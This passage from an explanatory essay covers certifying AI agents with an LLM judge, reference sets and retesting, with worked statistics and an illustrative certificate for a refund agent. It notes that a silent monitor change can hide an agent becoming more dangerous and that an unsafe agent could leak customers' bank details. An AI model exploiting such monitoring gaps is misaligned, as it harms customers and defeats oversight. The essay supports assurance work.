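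But a change in the monitor can hide a change in the agent. If the silent update described earlier coincided with the agent becoming twice as dangerous, the company's figures would show a slight improvement. An auditor who certifies monitoring should therefore check that the company regularly runs a reference set.

Good procedures don't show that a particular agent is safe, and this is the larger weakness. AIUC similarly distinguishes certification, which ordinarily shows that something meets stated criteria, from assurance about whether the controls on a specific deployment work, and adds that neither guarantees safety. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, which makes sense because a test of one version soon goes out of date, and certifying a process doesn't measure the current version's error rate.

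### Who pays for a wrong decision

If an unsafe refund agent passes, the people whose bank details it leaks are harmed first, followed by the company that deployed it. AIUC states that a certificate doesn't transfer accountability away from a financial institution. If a safe agent fails, the developer pays for another test and loses sales, and buyers go without a useful product.

A certifier can balance these costs with a simple rule. Let *q* be the chance, given all the evidence, that the agent is over the limit. Certifying it has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a wrong pass, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) times the cost of a wrong fail. The certifier should therefore certify only if:

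*q* < cost of a wrong fail / (cost of a wrong fail + cost of a wrong pass)

*q* has to be below 5% if a wrong pass is 19 times as bad as a wrong fail, and below 50% if the two are equally bad.

Different people bear the two costs. A developer who ignored the harm to customers would put the cost of a wrong pass near zero, and the rule would then approve almost any agent. Developers also choose and pay their auditors. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that its insurance business would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives AIUC a real incentive to avoid wrong passes if it bears a large share of those losses, but a weak one if another insurer does. The incentive also covers only harms that lead to claims.

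Regular retesting shifts the burden from customers to developers. Suppose an agent loses its certificate the first time a quarterly test on 1,000 new trajectories produces more than 20 flags. The table shows what would happen to agents that never change.

| Expected flags per test | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing four in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 99% |
| 15 | 92% | 71% |
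| 20 | 56% | 10% |
| 23 | 31% | 1% |

Required retests therefore make agents more likely to fail, unlike optional repeated attempts, which let a developer keep the best result. They quickly remove agents that exceed the limit, but they also remove nearly a third of agents that average 15 flags, which is well within the limit. A scheme could avoid many of these wrongful failures by testing a larger sample after a narrow failure, before it withdraws the certificate.

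### What a bounded certificate would state

A bounded certificate limits its claim to what the evidence supports. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to publish enough for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. The table uses made-up details to show how a certifier might do this for the second agent from the earlier calculations.

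| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent 4.2, with its model snapshot, prompt, tools and permissions |
| Task range | Refunds up to $50 for customers who write in English; no account closures |
| Policy | Safety policy version 3, attached |
| Sample | 1,000 runs, drawn at random from the agent's work in January 2027 |
| Judge | Exact snapshot, prompt and settings; one run per trajectory |
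| Judge's error rates | Flagged 45 of 50 unsafe reference trajectories and passed 147 of 150 safe ones |
| Judge's stability | 29 flags in the run that counted; 27 and 31 in two repeat runs |
| Human review | Two people read all 29 flagged trajectories and confirmed 9 as unsafe |
| Claim | Fewer than 2% of runs in the task range are unsafe, with at least 90% confidence |
| Expiry | Three months after the test, or at the first retest trigger |
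| Retest triggers | A new model, prompt, tool or permission; a wider task range; a serious incident |

The claim comes from two limits. With 9 confirmed cases in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that are unsafe and caught by the judge is about 1.57%. Dividing that by 80%, the earlier lower limit on the judge's sensitivity, gives an upper limit of just under 2% on the share of all runs that are unsafe, with the same 90% combined confidence as before. A tenth confirmed case would raise this limit to about 2.1%, and the certifier would have to refuse the certificate or test more trajectories.

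The certificate should also state that its calculation assumes the two readers are correct, the runs are independent, and the judge catches this agent's unsafe runs as often as it catches those in the reference set.

AIUC already recommends much of the agent's part of this record to financial institutions, including the tested configuration, the permitted tasks, the date and scope of testing, open findings and the events that require reassessment. These events include changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions, number of users and threat environment. When a change affects only part of the system, AIUC prefers to reassess only that part. For example, if the refund company raised its limit to $100, the certifier could test only refunds between $50 and $100.

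The entries about the judge are closer to the international network's guidance. AIUC's recommended evidence package includes test methods, acceptance criteria and limitations, so a certifier could add the judge's version and error rates without changing the package's structure.

Replacing the judge doesn't have to end the certificate, because the saved verdicts still describe the version of the agent the certifier tested. Before the next test, the certifier runs the new judge on the reference set and publishes its error rates. If the certificate also relies on a runtime monitor to catch harms between tests, changing that monitor should trigger a retest, because customers would then have a different safeguard from the one the certifier checked.
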